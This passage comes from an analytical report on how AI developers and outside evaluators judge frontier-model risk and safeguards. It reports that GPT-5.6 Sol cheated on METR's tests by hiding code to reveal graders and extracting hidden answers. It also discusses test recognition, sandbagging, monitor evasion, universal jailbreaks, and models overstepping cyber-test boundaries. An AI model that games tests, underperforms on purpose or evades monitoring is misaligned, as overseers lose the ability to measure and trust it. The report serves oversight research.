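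But the trial cannot rule out that the models gave some uplift, or that later models or people who are better at using them could pose a danger. The participants also did not have to obtain materials, set up a laboratory or join the steps into one project. Hong and colleagues warn that the results may not be suitable for estimating worst-case risk.

Even if the true gain were exactly 1.4-fold, the SAG would still have to decide whether that was "meaningful" assistance, because OpenAI has not set a numerical threshold for the term. A 40% improvement might matter little if almost every attempt still failed at a later step, but a great deal if thousands of people were trying.

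### When the model cheats or recognises the test

Testing a model directly avoids having to recruit people, but METR's test of GPT-5.6 Sol showed that it has other problems. In June 2026, METR (2026) gave Sol software tasks to estimate its 50% time horizon, which is the time a human would need for tasks that the model completes half the time (eWeek, *METR Test Finds OpenAI GPT-5.6 Sol’s Long-Task Score Hinges on Scoring Rules*, 2026).

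METR detected cheating more often in Sol than in any other public model it had evaluated with the same basic set-up. In one task, Sol hid code in its interim submissions to reveal the tests METR would use to grade it. In another, it extracted hidden source code that contained the expected answer. METR's estimate depended on how it counted these attempts.

| Treatment of cheating attempts | Estimated time horizon | 95% confidence interval |
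|---|---|---|
| Count them as failures, METR's standard method | 11.3 hours | 5 to 40 hours |
| Discard them | 71 hours | 13 to 11,400 hours |
| Count them as successes | More than 270 hours | Not stated; beyond the tasks' reliable range |

Transformer's *GPT-5.6 cheats so much its testers couldn’t measure it* points out that the highest figure amounts to nearly seven working weeks. Discarding the attempts does not give a sensible middle value, because METR then has no data for several of the long tasks that would have been most informative.

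None of the three treatments is clearly right. A model that cheats might also have been able to solve the task honestly, so counting every cheating attempt as a failure could understate its ability. Counting these attempts as successes credits the model with work it didn't do. Breaking into a grading system is also a kind of hacking, so cheating that spoils a measurement of research ability may be evidence of cybersecurity ability.

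METR considered none of the numbers robust. It still concluded that Sol did not meet OpenAI's Critical threshold for self-improvement, based on other benchmark scores from OpenAI and the long-term trend in AI capabilities. That conclusion was probably right, but it depended partly on OpenAI's own figures and partly on the assumption that progress had not suddenly jumped, which is one of the things a test should check. OpenAI also had to approve METR's post before publication. METR says the review did not change its conclusions, but it warns the public not to treat the evaluation as robust formal oversight.

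In September 2025, OpenAI and Apollo Research, which tests AI systems for deceptive behaviour, reported that models can also recognise tests. METR likewise saw Sol reason about its evaluation environment. A model that can tell a test from ordinary use could behave differently in each, which would make test results less useful for predicting what it will do for customers.

A model may sandbag, meaning that it does worse on a test than it would under real conditions. OpenAI proposes either to find testing methods that overcome sandbagging or to assume a conservative upper bound on what the model can do. It still lists sandbagging as a subject for further research and does not explain how to calculate the upper bound.

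Good behaviour in tests may also become harder to interpret. METR found it somewhat reassuring that Sol's misconduct was so visible, because OpenAI had caught it through monitoring and shared the incidents. METR could worry more about a future model that showed much less misconduct, since it might have learned to avoid detection. Determining whether such a model was behaving well or hiding its misconduct would require deep access to the developer's internal systems, which outside testers do not normally get before a release.

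On 30 November 2026, OpenAI's chief executive and president called for industry-wide capability thresholds based partly on perplexity, according to Anews' *OpenAI proposes limits on superintelligence to preserve human control* (2026). This simpler measure tracks how well a model predicts the next piece of text, so the test has no task environment for a model to break into.

Perplexity has serious drawbacks, though. InfoCom's *Η OpenAI προτείνει όρια και δικλίδες ασφαλείας για την υπερνοημοσύνη* (2026), citing TechCrunch, reports that OpenAI's own chief scientist, Jakub Pachocki, acknowledges that perplexity values are hard to compare between companies and miss gains from step-by-step reasoning. Perplexity also doesn't show whether a model could help a novice get through a failed experiment. It might help companies agree on when to examine a model more closely, but it could not replace tests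 based on a threat model.

### Applying safeguards before the answer is clear

A developer that cannot tell whether a model has crossed a threshold can treat it as though it has. Anthropic did this in May 2025 when it released Claude Opus 4 under AI Safety Level 3 (ASL-3), a stronger set of protections than it had used for any earlier model.

Under Anthropic's policy at the time, a model needed the stronger protections, called ASL-3, if it could significantly help people with a basic scientific or technical education to obtain, produce or deploy chemical, biological, radiological or nuclear weapons. Claude 3.7 Sonnet, the previous model, was far enough below this threshold to need only the ordinary protections, ASL-2. But it had improved on some tests related to biological weapons, so Anthropic decided to prepare ASL-3 protections for its next leading model before it knew whether they would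 be necessary.

Claude Opus 4 did clearly better than its predecessor on several tests, including ones on acquiring viruses. Some outside red-teamers reported that it behaved qualitatively differently from any model they had tested. Anthropic had not established that the model was over the threshold, but concluded that it "could not rule out" the need for ASL-3. It did rule out the need for the next level, ASL-4, as its policy required. Claude Sonnet 4, a less capable model from the same generation, showed smaller gains that did not approach the threshold.

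The policy also required Anthropic to apply the higher standard to any model that it had not yet determined to be sufficiently far below the threshold, so an inconclusive test counted in favour of more protection. If the policy had instead required proof of danger, the same inconclusive test would have allowed Anthropic to release Opus 4 with the ordinary safeguards.

Anthropic added classifiers that monitored conversations and blocked a narrow range of information, at first only about biological weapons. Vetted organisations could get exemptions from some of this blocking, so that legitimate scientists were not shut out entirely. Anthropic also adopted more than 100 security controls to make the model's weights harder to steal.

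Anthropic found that the closer a model is to a threshold, the longer it takes to determine whether the model has crossed it. The main benefit of applying the safeguards early was that they were in place during that time. The company could also find faults in them before it was certain that it needed them. If Opus 4 turned out to be less dangerous than it feared, it could still remove or adjust the safeguards.

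The classifiers mostly burdened Anthropic and its legitimate users. They needed extra computing power, which Anthropic called moderate, and sometimes blocked harmless questions. They might, for example, have refused to help a student who asked about vaccine production. Such refusals do real harm when millions of people use a model, but the harm seems small compared with mistakenly giving an attacker months of expert assistance.

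OpenAI has taken the same approach. In June 2025 its executives expected upcoming models to reach the High level in biology (Fortune, 2025), and the company soon applied that classification to ChatGPT agent as a precaution. That December, a brief Bloomberg item reported that OpenAI was planning as though new models could pose a High risk (Coulton, 2025). In February 2026 the company treated GPT-5.3-Codex as High in cybersecurity without definitive evidence that the model had reached that level.

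In cybersecurity, too much caution can also reduce safety. OpenAI says its safeguards for GPT-5.6 Sol block roughly ten times more potentially harmful activity than those for earlier models, and acknowledges that they can hinder harmless users. Some of those users will be defenders trying to repair their own systems. OpenAI's tests suggested that GPT-5.6 was better at finding and fixing flaws than at using them in real attacks, so blocking too much could leave more flaws unfixed. OpenAI lets people retry a blocked request on a less capable model, but this only partly solves the problem because some tasks may need the stronger one.

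Precaution also makes the classification less informative. When a developer announces that it is "treating" a model as High, outsiders cannot tell whether its experts found strong evidence of danger or ran out of time. The developer is also under less pressure to finish the investigation, since the safeguards are already in place. It could reduce these problems by publishing what evidence would lead it to lift the precaution and when it expects to have that evidence.

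Precaution is far more disruptive at the Critical level, because OpenAI committed in version 2 to halt further development of such a model until it had specified adequate safeguards and security controls. Saying "we cannot rule it out", as OpenAI did about Astra in August 2026, could hold up the company's most valuable project. This gives the company a strong reason to wait for firmer evidence at the level where a wrong guess would do the most damage.

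## How is it decided that safeguards work well enough?

Once OpenAI treats a model as High, the SAG judges whether the model's safeguards "sufficiently minimize" the risk of severe harm. It relies mainly on the Safeguards Report, and OpenAI sets no numerical limit on residual risk. In practice, the SAG looks at test results for individual safeguards and an argument that the safeguards together leave little risk.

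### From routes to harm to residual risk

For each route to severe harm in the Safeguards Report, OpenAI asks staff to identify safeguards that exist or should be built. Staff then choose how to measure each safeguard's effectiveness and set an "efficacy threshold", the result the safeguard has to reach.

Suppose a novice wants help with a failed experiment. He could ask the model directly, split the problem into harmless-looking questions across several accounts, or get a stolen copy of the model that never refuses. Refusal training helps against direct requests, but it helps much less against split-up questions and does nothing against theft. Staff might therefore add security controls on the model's weights and monitoring that links related accounts. If they only listed the safeguards, they could easily miss a route that none of them covers.

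The efficacy thresholds replace the before-and-after scoring of the 2023 beta. Running a capability test with a model's safeguards on mostly shows whether the model refuses the test questions. It gives little evidence of whether a determined person could get the answers some other way.

Staff might report limitations such as red-teamers having only two weeks or testing an older version of a filter. OpenAI expects most launches to reuse existing safeguards and need little new testing. Reusing them is efficient, but a filter that works on a chatbot may miss things when the model can browse the web and run code, so someone has to check that the old evidence still applies.

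### Claims about malicious users

OpenAI describes three claims that can support the case that safeguards against misuse work well enough. Staff need to address every plausible known route to misuse with at least one of these claims.

The robustness claim is that users cannot get the dangerous help out of the model. Refusal training and removing dangerous material from the training data both support this claim. Red-teamers can test it by measuring how often they succeed with a given amount of time and money. OpenAI can also pay members of the public for jailbreaks they find, and count the jailbreaks found in earlier deployments.

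The usage monitoring claim is that even if the model gives a user some harmful help, OpenAI will catch the user before the harm reaches an unacceptable scale. Testers measure a monitor's recall, the share of dangerous conversations it flags, and its precision, the share of its flags that are correct. OpenAI also proposes to measure how quickly reviewers respond, how long staff take to fix a known jailbreak, and how many accounts a red-teamer can open without detection.

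The trusted access claim is that the people who get the model will not misuse it. For example, a university laboratory might get detailed answers about viruses that an anonymous user would not. OpenAI proposes to test this claim by widening access in stages and watching for abuse, but such a test gives only weak evidence about rare attackers. If one customer in 100,000 were dangerous, a trial with 1,000 customers would have about a 99% chance of including no dangerous customers.

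### Claims about a misaligned model

A misaligned model could cause harm without any malicious user, so OpenAI has a separate set of claims for this risk.

| Claim | What OpenAI would need to show | Example of a test |
|---|---|---|
| Lack of autonomous capability | The model cannot carry out the harm by itself | Give it long tasks like those in the threat model and see whether it can finish them without direction |
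| Value alignment | The model applies human values in new situations and shows very few signs of deception or scheming | Red-teamers build situations that invite harmful behaviour, and staff look for failures in past deployments |
| Instruction alignment | The model follows even vague instructions, and those instructions rule out the routes to harm | Run it at large scale or in realistic settings and look for violations, such as lying to a user or trying to escape a container |
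| System oversight | People and monitoring models detect harmful actions and stop them | Red-teamers train a hostile agent, or pretend to be one, and measure how often the monitors catch it |
| System architecture | The model lacks the access or permissions it would need | Testers attack the isolation, and check whether the model can break simpler versions of the security controls |

The claim that a model lacks autonomous capability is probably the easiest to support, but it stops being true as models improve. The two alignment claims depend on the model behaving in tests as it would elsewhere, which is doubtful if it can recognise a test.

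Oversight and architecture look more promising for now, because testers can assume that the model is hostile and check whether the system contains it. The "canary" tests of simplified security controls are useful because a model that cannot break them will probably fail against the real ones. But a human pretending to be a hostile agent may miss attacks that a very capable model would find. OpenAI acknowledges that many of the techniques behind these claims need further research.

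### How much risk do imperfect safeguards leave?

An example with invented numbers shows how a safeguard's success rate relates to residual risk. Suppose 100 people a year try to make a biological weapon. If 1 succeeds without the model and 3 succeed with its unrestricted help, the model adds 2 successes a year.

Suppose also that each attempt depends on one request for help, and that blocking the request leaves the attacker with his original chance of success. The expected number of successes is then 1 plus twice the share of requests that get through.

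| Share of requests the safeguards stop | Expected successes a year |
|---|---|
| 0% | 3 |
| 70% | 1.6 |
| 90% | 1.2 |
| 99% | 1.02 |

Even perfect safeguards would leave 1 success a year, because that risk exists without the model. The 90% safeguard leaves an added risk of 0.2 successes a year and the 70% safeguard leaves 0.6, which is three times as much. (The baseline itself would be higher if a rival's model already offered the same help, which is the subject of a later section.)

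The SAG's three options would apply to these numbers as follows:

- Recommend deployment: the SAG might do so for the 90% safeguard if it considered 0.2 added successes small enough and trusted the tests.
- Ask for more evidence: perhaps the 90% figure came from testers with little experience of jailbreaking.
- Find the safeguards inadequate: with the 70% safeguard, the SAG might recommend a second filter, or a release limited to vetted laboratories.

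How much a second filter helps depends on whether it misses the same requests as the first layer. If two layers each let 10% of dangerous requests through and fail independently, only 1% get past both. But if the same trick defeats both, up to 10% could get through. For example, if the refusal training and the filter both depend on recognising biological terms, an attacker might get past both by disguising a question about a virus as one about computer code. The SAG therefore needs to know how the layers perform together as well as individually.

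A real attacker can also try again. If a safeguard has a 90% chance of blocking each request, independent of the others, an attacker who tries 20 phrasings of his question has an 88% chance of getting at least one answer. Account bans matter largely because they limit these retries.

### Why a clean test result can mislead

Suppose testers try 300 dangerous requests and the safeguards stop every one. If the trials are independent and each has the same chance of failure, the true failure rate is below about 1% with 95% confidence. At a failure rate of 1%, the chance of no failures in 300 trials would be 0.99^300, or about 5%, and at a higher rate it would be lower.

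Attackers break this assumption because they can work out what triggered a refusal and choose their next prompt accordingly. Once an attacker finds a universal jailbreak, his success rate could jump from near zero to near 100%, and he can post the method online for others. The 300 trials measure how the safeguards handle the kinds of prompts in the test, but the attacker is looking for a kind that the test left out.

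The trials may also be less varied than they look. If testers rewrite one jailbreak 300 times, they have arguably tested one idea. And if OpenAI trains its filters on the successful attacks and then reruns them, a perfect score mainly shows that the filters now block those attacks.

A more useful measure is how much effort a skilled and motivated person needs to find a universal jailbreak. If five experts each spend 200 hours looking and find none, that is better evidence than the model refusing 300 prompts, though a sixth expert might still find one.

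### The case of ChatGPT agent

OpenAI's *ChatGPT Agent System Card* (2025) gives the fullest public account of this kind of decision. ChatGPT agent, released on 17 July 2025, could browse the web, run code and carry out multi-step tasks. It was the first model OpenAI treated as High in biology.

OpenAI did not have definitive evidence that the model reached the threshold. The model scored below the median expert on open-ended questions about faulty laboratory protocols. Seven outside experts found that it could do days of research in minutes, but that its mistakes could set back a semi-experienced person by months. SecureBio, a biosecurity organisation, tested it on ten questions that required a thorough literature search. The model answered four, compared with an average of 1.5 for OpenAI's earlier model o3.

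OpenAI's previous models had already been close to the threshold. OpenAI reasoned that several small improvements could together push a model over it, even if none looked important alone. The SAG recommended treating the launch as High.

The threat model had two main pathways. In one, the AI model helps a novice obtain or create a known biological threat and use it. In the other, which outside experts identified, it helps an expert create or modify one. OpenAI judged that either kind of attacker would need to question the model persistently for weeks or months. It therefore focused on preventing universal jailbreaks, because an attacker could use a single one for that whole time.

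OpenAI trained the model to refuse all help with weapons and to avoid giving detailed, actionable help with biology that could be used for good or harm. It added two filters. A fast classifier picked out content about biology, and a slower reasoning model then decided whether the user could safely see it. Automated systems and human reviewers also looked for accounts to ban. The table gives OpenAI's results.

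| Safeguard | Test material | Result |
|---|---|---|
| Refusal training | Difficult prompts from red-teamers with relevant PhDs | 87.9% safe answers, against 77.9% for the earlier o4-mini |
| Refusal training | Borderline and high-risk prompts resembling real traffic | 96.9% safe answers, against 90.5% for o4-mini |
| Topic classifier | Sample representing real traffic | 96.0% recall, 73.7% precision |
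| Reasoning monitor | Difficult examples, including jailbreaks that an older version had missed | 83.8% recall, 64.7% precision |

Multiplying these rates does not give a reliable estimate of how often dangerous answers would get through. The two filters together would catch about 80% of such answers (0.960 × 0.838), and the model would give them to 12.1% of the hardest prompts, so a dangerous answer would get through on about 2.4% of those prompts. But the tests used different material, and OpenAI tested the monitor on examples chosen because they were hard, which makes the estimate too pessimistic for ordinary requests. It may be far too optimistic about a jailbreak that defeats every layer.

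Among the hard examples, about 35% of the conversations that the reasoning monitor flagged were not dangerous. OpenAI accepted these false positives to catch more of the dangerous conversations.

#### What the testers broke

Sixteen red-teamers with PhDs relevant to biosafety made 179 submissions. They thought 110 showed unsafe behaviour and flagged the rest for review, including 25 in which the model seemed too cautious. Sixteen submissions exceeded OpenAI's internal thresholds for biological risk. For each, OpenAI either fixed the problem or decided after manual review that its policy allowed the content.

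FAR.AI, an AI safety research organisation, spent 40 hours over two weeks testing ChatGPT agent's safeguards and found three partial vulnerabilities, each of which let an attack past some layers but not all. It warned that the system relied heavily on monitoring the model's reasoning and use of tools, which could become a single point of failure. It still thought ChatGPT agent was more resistant to biological jailbreaks than other models it had tested in a comparable way.

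The UK AI Security Institute (UK AISI), a government body that tests AI models, had more success against the safeguards. Over four rounds, it found seven universal attacks that also worked on early versions of ChatGPT agent. Its testers began with o3 and an earlier set of safeguards, and they could read OpenAI's policy text and the monitors' reasoning, which an ordinary attacker could not. OpenAI describes a cycle in which the institute tested a prototype, the company strengthened it, and the institute tested it again.

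OpenAI patched all seven attacks. Transformer's *OpenAI hits the biorisk alarm with Agent* credits the institute with making the product safer. When OpenAI published the system card, though, it still planned to send the institute the updated system for further testing. The patches show that those attacks no longer worked, but the fact that seven had succeeded is a reason to expect that more could be found.

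OpenAI also tested whether the model, with safeguards on, helped people without a background in biology. They took 60-minute written quizzes on making anthrax or abrin, a plant toxin. They averaged 44.7% on abrin without AI and 50.5% with ChatGPT agent, compared with 37.8% and 36.9% on anthrax.

These results are fairly good evidence against a large effect, the kind OpenAI designed the study to detect, but they do not rule out a smaller one. An hour is also very short compared with the weeks or months in OpenAI's threat model, so the study provides little evidence about someone who learns over time which questions the model will answer.

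To test enforcement, OpenAI put two days of red-team traffic through its ordinary review process. The process sent all the active red-teamers to high-risk human review, and staff banned their accounts. An attacker who asked only a few questions a week might be harder to spot.

#### The SAG's conclusion

The SAG found that the safeguards sufficiently minimized the risk. OpenAI acknowledged that someone might discover a new universal jailbreak after launch. It gave three main reasons for accepting this risk: such jailbreaks would be hard to find, people looking for them might get banned, and its bounty programme and repair team should catch those that became public.

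That last reason is weaker than it looks, because the most dangerous attacker would have no incentive to publish a jailbreak. OpenAI would then have to notice the jailbreak in the attacker's conversations, using monitors that the attacker might have designed it to evade.

OpenAI also listed several smaller residual risks. Experts might disagree about which biology is harmless. A user might see forbidden material in a summary of the model's reasoning before a filter blocked the final answer. Someone might assemble dangerous knowledge from many harmless answers. OpenAI called this last risk low because of the novice study, but a one-hour quiz seems too limited to support that conclusion.

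Outside reactions differed. *Risky Business*, an assessment by the security non-profit Nuclear Threat Initiative, praised the precautionary classification and the extensive external red-teaming. *ChatGPT Agent*, an online commentary, objected that OpenAI did not say whether it had met its own High standard for security controls and did not discuss safeguards against misalignment. Both omissions matter because OpenAI's framework requires those security controls at this level and can also call for a misalignment report.

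The SAG's conclusion was probably reasonable, but much of the reassurance came from the model's limited capabilities. An attacker who got past every safeguard would still have received advice with serious mistakes in it. The same safeguard results would have been much less reassuring if the model had been far above the threshold.

### The evidence a year later

By July 2026 OpenAI could rely much less on its models' limited abilities. SecureBio's *GPT-5.6 Sol Pre-Release Testing Report* (2026) found that Sol, with OpenAI's biology filters switched off, was highly capable on all of SecureBio's biology benchmarks. If the safeguards failed, Sol would therefore be a more useful assistant than ChatGPT agent had been.

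OpenAI also added activation classifiers for Sol and Terra, the larger GPT-5.6 models. These classifiers monitor a model's internal activity while it writes and can stop an unsafe answer partway through. Other systems look for dangerous patterns across several conversations, which more directly addresses the worry about attackers who collect information in small pieces.

The testing was also much larger. OpenAI used more than 700,000 GPU hours on automated searches for universal jailbreaks, equivalent to running one chip for about 80 years, and committed to continue automated red-teaming after release. Automated searching is a better test against adaptive attackers than a fixed list of prompts. But GPU hours only measure effort, so the SAG also needs to know how many jailbreaks the search found and whether it was still finding new ones at the end.

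In one published jailbreak test of GPT-5.6, simulated attackers have a budget and can adapt over a conversation. OpenAI reports the model's worst-case performance as that budget grows, and Sol did about as well as its predecessor, GPT-5.5. This test is closer to the SAG's question than the single percentages for ChatGPT agent. However, it covers the model without its surrounding filters, and OpenAI calls the results "directional rather than definitive".

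Sol's own refusals still left large gaps in cybersecurity. When OpenAI introduced Astra in September, it disclosed that Sol had refused only 59% of requests in its cyber jailbreak tests, compared with 91.5% for Astra. Sol's release had therefore depended heavily on protections outside the model.

Those outer layers can also fail, and more testing has not eliminated universal jailbreaks. Digital Watch's *GPT-5.5 ranks among strongest models in UK cyber evaluation* reports that UK AISI's experts found a universal jailbreak for GPT-5.5 that drew out prohibited content for every malicious cyber query OpenAI had supplied, including in longer tasks where the model acted as an agent.

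### Should "sufficiently minimize" have a number?

The word "sufficiently" leaves the limit to judgement, but OpenAI claimed in April 2025 that its new framework had stronger requirements for what it means in practice. The efficacy thresholds do add to the requirements. For ChatGPT agent, OpenAI required the topic classifier to catch at least 95% of biology content. But OpenAI has not published a rule for combining such figures into a total, or a limit on that total.

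*An Approach to Technical AGI Safety and Security* (Google DeepMind, 2025) uses a similarly open standard, requiring a safety case for misuse to show that the risk is "tolerably low". A developer can argue either that the model lacks a dangerous ability or that safeguards control it, but neither argument comes with a numerical threshold for "tolerably low".

*An Example Safety Case for Safeguards Against Misuse* (Clymer, Weinbaum and colleagues, 2025) describes an imaginary developer that sets a limit, T, on the expected harm that an AI assistant adds, for instance in deaths a year. The developer may release the assistant only if it estimates that the added harm is below T. The paper uses the safety case format, which OpenAI also hopes to apply to training runs.

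#### Turning red-teaming into a risk estimate

The developer first asks experts to write a representative set of harmful requests. Red-teamers then try to get useful answers to them, and the developer records how many requests each person has succeeded with over time. The developer also runs a separate test to estimate how much time an attacker would lose to account bans, then combines the two results to estimate how long it would take to get around the safeguards.

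Clymer and colleagues use that cost to estimate how many attackers would give up. They calculate the yearly risk in each situation as

R = a × D × ∫ p(t) f(t) dt

Here *a* is the expected number of attempts a year, *D* is the expected damage from a successful attempt, *p(t)* is the chance that an attacker succeeds after spending time *t*, and *f(t)* describes how much time attackers are willing to spend. The integral averages the chance of success over attackers with different amounts of patience. The added risk is R with the safeguarded assistant minus R with no assistant.

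Safeguards lower *p(t)* by making every stage take longer. Suppose, again with invented numbers, that a novice with unrestricted help reaches a 10% chance of success after 30 days. If getting past the safeguards takes another 60 days, he reaches 10% only on day 90. If half of all attackers would persist for 30 days but only one in twenty for 90, the safeguards prevent a lot of harm even though someone can eventually break them.

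The approach also deals with attacks that appear after release. The developer keeps testing, and has a month to respond if its forecasts show the risk approaching T. It can repair the safeguards or, in an extreme case, restrict access. In one simulation, a universal jailbreak suddenly defeats all the safeguards, but a one-month response is fast enough because attackers need time to do the work and the risk takes three months to pass T.

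#### The case for a limit

The strongest reason to set a number is that it connects test results to a decision. In the example with 100 attempts, suppose OpenAI had decided in advance to allow at most 0.5 added successes a year. The safeguard that stops 90% of requests would pass and the one that stops 70% would fail. If the standard were only to "sufficiently minimize" the risk, someone who wanted to launch could defend either safeguard.

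A limit fixed in advance is also harder to relax under pressure. If the estimated risk exceeds the limit just before a launch, leadership can raise the limit or dispute the estimate, but either would leave a record. Developers can also use a numerical model to see which improvements would reduce risk most. If most of the remaining risk comes from attackers who return after a ban, identity checks may reduce it more than another round of refusal training.

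#### The case against

The main problem is that nobody knows the most important inputs. Severe attacks are so rare that experts have to guess how many people attempt them and how much damage a success would do. They could easily get the number of attempts wrong by a factor of ten, which could change the decision. If the example had 1,000 attempts instead of 100, with the same success rates, the 90% safeguard would add 2 successes a year and exceed the limit.

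Clymer and colleagues call their calculation a "toy model" with highly uncertain parameters. It assumes that attempts are independent and that their number stays fixed, and they accept that some assumptions are false. Developers can compensate by making cautious choices at each step, but several cautious choices multiplied together can produce an alarming result for a fairly safe product. They warn that this could amount to "crying wolf". Staff might then learn to ignore the result.

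The method also works better for slow attacks. A novice making a virus might need months, which gives the developer time to react, but a hacker with a universal jailbreak might do serious damage in days. Clymer and colleagues leave such fast threats as an open problem, and OpenAI's models are now most dangerous in cybersecurity.

Finally, a limit can encourage people to adjust the inputs. If an estimate comes out slightly above the limit, staff will probably look harder for reasons to lower it than they would have looked for reasons to raise it had it come out slightly below.

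These objections are good reasons not to let one number decide a launch, but weaker reasons to use no numbers at all. The number of people who attempt an attack is also uncertain under OpenAI's wording, and the SAG has to make some assumption about it to find the residual risk acceptable, even if no one writes the assumption down.

Clymer and colleagues also suggest a standard in which the developer tries to show that a dangerous model with safeguards poses no more risk than a less capable model without them. For OpenAI, this could mean showing that a model rated High, with its safeguards, is about as safe as one that falls below High. The developer would still have to estimate the risks, but errors in estimating the number of attackers would affect both sides of the comparison and partly cancel out.

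OpenAI could sensibly start by publishing limits on things it can measure, such as how many hours skilled red-teamers must spend without finding a universal jailbreak, and how quickly staff must fix one. It could also publish a rough range for the total risk and the assumptions behind it. If one assumption was "100 attempts a year", an outside biosecurity expert could then argue that the right figure was 1,000.

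## What do outside experts add to the review?

Outside experts can find dangers and mistakes that a company's own staff have missed, and they have less to lose by reporting them. But no outside tester or reviewer can stop a release at OpenAI or Anthropic. How much outside experts add depends mostly on what the company lets them see and publish.

### Four jobs for an outsider

Outside experts can test a model's capabilities, attack its safeguards, comment on the evidence given to the company's review body, or check whether the company follows its own policy. They tend to find different problems in each role.

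Suppose OpenAI plans to release a model rated High in biology, and its Safeguards Report relies on a filter that catches 95% of dangerous requests. A capability tester might find that the model can help with a laboratory step that OpenAI's own tests left out. A red-teamer might get past the filter by writing in a rare language. An expert who reads the report might notice that the 95% figure was measured on last year's prompts. Someone checking compliance might discover that engineers never switched the filter on for one group of customers.

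To test capabilities, outside experts need the same low-refusal version of the model and the same tools as the company's own testers, and enough time to learn how to get good work out of it. Access to the model's raw reasoning and its checkpoints (copies saved during training) also helps. Their tests, like the company's, give only a lower bound on what the model can do.

Some outside testers also study what a model tends to do. In July 2026 Apollo Research tested GPT-5.6 Sol for deception, sabotage and scheming (secretly pursuing goals the developers did not intend) and compared it with recent OpenAI models and pre-release checkpoints. Apollo Research's *Scheming research* reports no evidence that Sol posed a substantially higher risk of catastrophic scheming than those models.

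Capability tests can themselves be risky, because testers sometimes lower the safeguards on purpose. OpenAI (2026) disclosed in August that two outside partners had identified incidents in which its models acted beyond the intended boundaries of cyber tests. It attributed the incidents to the test configurations and controls, combined with the models' growing capabilities.

Experts who test safeguards by attacking them need the product as customers will get it, with every filter running, and permission to continue when the company would normally ban them. They do better if they can also see which layer stopped them. They can show that a weakness exists but can't rule out others. OpenAI's *Working with US CAISI and UK AISI* (2025) reports that the US Center for AI Standards and Innovation, a government body, at first thought two security flaws in ChatGPT agent were useless to attackers, but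 then combined them with another technique into an attack that worked about half the time.

An expert asked to assess the evidence needs the full Capabilities and Safeguards Reports, the data behind them and a chance to question the staff who wrote them. She can then judge whether the conclusions follow and whether the staff overlooked another explanation, but she will usually have to trust that the data are complete. OpenAI notes that such experts need not specialise in AI. A virologist, for example, could say whether a written test resembles real laboratory work. Outside experts gave OpenAI this kind of advice on gpt-oss, whose weights the company released in 2025.

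Checking compliance requires the most intrusive access: internal messages, monitoring logs, records of decisions and private conversations with staff. At OpenAI, a compliance checker would want to know what the Safety Advisory Group (SAG) recommended before a launch and what leadership did next. The checker could establish whether the company kept its promises, but a company that keeps them may still have a weak policy.

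OpenAI's Preparedness Framework doesn't guarantee outside testing or advice. OpenAI brings in outsiders to test capabilities or attack safeguards only if it thinks a deployment warrants it and suitable testers are available, and the SAG decides whether to seek independent opinions on the evidence it reviews. The framework doesn't assign anyone outside OpenAI to check compliance, but employees can report possible violations, which OpenAI commits to investigating.

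Some of this flexibility is sensible, since few organisations can run a good biology test and not every minor update needs one. But OpenAI decides when its own work needs checking, and it will be most tempted to skip the check when a launch is urgent.

### METR's review of an Anthropic Risk Report

METR's review of Anthropic's August 2026 Risk Report is an example of an outside opinion on a developer's written argument. METR examined the section on automated research, which covers the risk that AI systems speed up AI development until people can no longer oversee it.

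METR accepted Anthropic's conclusion that catastrophic risk was low, but thought the company's models might already be over the early warning threshold. Both can be true, because a model can cross a warning threshold while the risk is still low. Anthropic announced in November that it had met the threshold, which suggests METR's doubt was reasonable, though it doesn't prove METR was right about July.

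SecureBio, a biosecurity organisation, reviewed only one part of the argument, the chapter on chemical and biological weapons, according to NDTV's *Anthropic Grants Outside Evaluator METR Employee-Level Access In AI Safety Push*. Splitting the work this way makes good use of each group's expertise, but both reviewers could easily miss a problem that falls between two chapters.

Even the much wider access METR received in October excludes customer data, legally privileged information and details of model architecture. If Anthropic argued that a model was safe because of how customers use it, METR would presumably have to rely on the company's summary of that use.

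The August report covered models that were already public, so METR's review came too late to affect their launches. METR's objections could still influence the safeguards on those models or the release decision for the next one.

METR also reviewed several companies at once for its *Frontier Risk Report (February to March 2026)* (2026). The participating companies gave METR access to their most capable internal models, including the models' raw reasoning, and information about how they used and monitored AI. METR wrote a private report for each company, and the companies approved which non-public information could appear in the public version. METR designed the exercise to be repeated periodically, whether or not a company is about to release something. Periodic reviews are a good way to notice growing risks inside a company, but they won't necessarily produce evidence in time for a particular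 launch.

### Why evaluators want to work inside the companies

Until recently, outsiders often tested only the final version of a model, shortly before its release. Apollo Research's *Embedded Evaluators are necessary for meaningful external testing* (2026) argues that this is too late. The behaviour behind the Hugging Face incident, for example, arose much earlier in development. A model might also do serious damage while only the developer's staff use it. The danger depends on the developer's monitoring and procedures as well as on the model. Apollo also worries that models can recognise when someone is testing them.

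An embedded evaluator works at the company for weeks or months with access to internal systems, and could see whether a model misbehaved in training, whether staff noticed, and what they did about it. A tester who receives the finished model might find no evidence of the misbehavior.

Outside experts can analyze only so much material in a short visit. Three outside researchers investigated the Hugging Face incident at OpenAI for six days in total, according to Mother Jones' *OpenAI's "independent assessment" doesn't look independent at all* (2026). They had so much material that they delegated much of the analysis to AI agents, though they acknowledged that the agents had significantly worse judgement than human researchers.

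METR and Redwood Research, another safety non-profit, tried a longer arrangement at OpenAI from 21 July to 11 August. Each sent one researcher to examine the company's system for monitoring its AI agents. The Straits Times' *External evaluators find flaws in OpenAI’s AI monitoring system in pilot review* reports that the researchers could see internal code and documents and speak to some technical staff, but OpenAI accompanied them on site and kept its devices on the premises. OpenAI received a 61-page report, and the public got a broad summary. OpenAI could redact sensitive information, and the evaluators could not independently disclose any redactions, so readers of the summary couldn't tell whether something important was missing.

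In September Anthropic pledged to bring in embedded evaluators with employee-level access. Sam Altman, OpenAI's chief executive, promised on 12 September that OpenAI would do the same.

### The November 2026 assessments at OpenAI

On 16 November, OpenAI announced in *Our first phase of embedded assessments* that it had made agreements with Apollo Research, METR, Transluce and Goodfire, which all study AI models for safety problems. Goodfire specialises in interpretability, which means working out what is happening inside a model as it runs.

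| Assessor | Scope | Length | Access | Publication |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Apollo Research | Whether models could covertly work against their developers, and whether OpenAI would detect it | Four months, with a team of six | Selected models and checkpoints, training data, test results, monitoring systems and approved staff | Two public reports, from which OpenAI can ask to redact confidential material |
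| METR | Misaligned behaviour in OpenAI's largest reinforcement learning run | Not stated | Checkpoints, samples of the model's behaviour in training and tests, and monitoring records from that run | Findings, after OpenAI redacts confidential material |
| Transluce | Quality and coverage of OpenAI's alignment tests | Six weeks | Selected models, the tests and their results, safety case documents and approved staff | Public findings, but no results about models used only inside OpenAI |
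| Goodfire | Monitoring and debugging of training runs, using the models' internal activity | Not stated | "Deep access" to internal models and systems | Mainly findings for OpenAI's own researchers, with some lessons made public |

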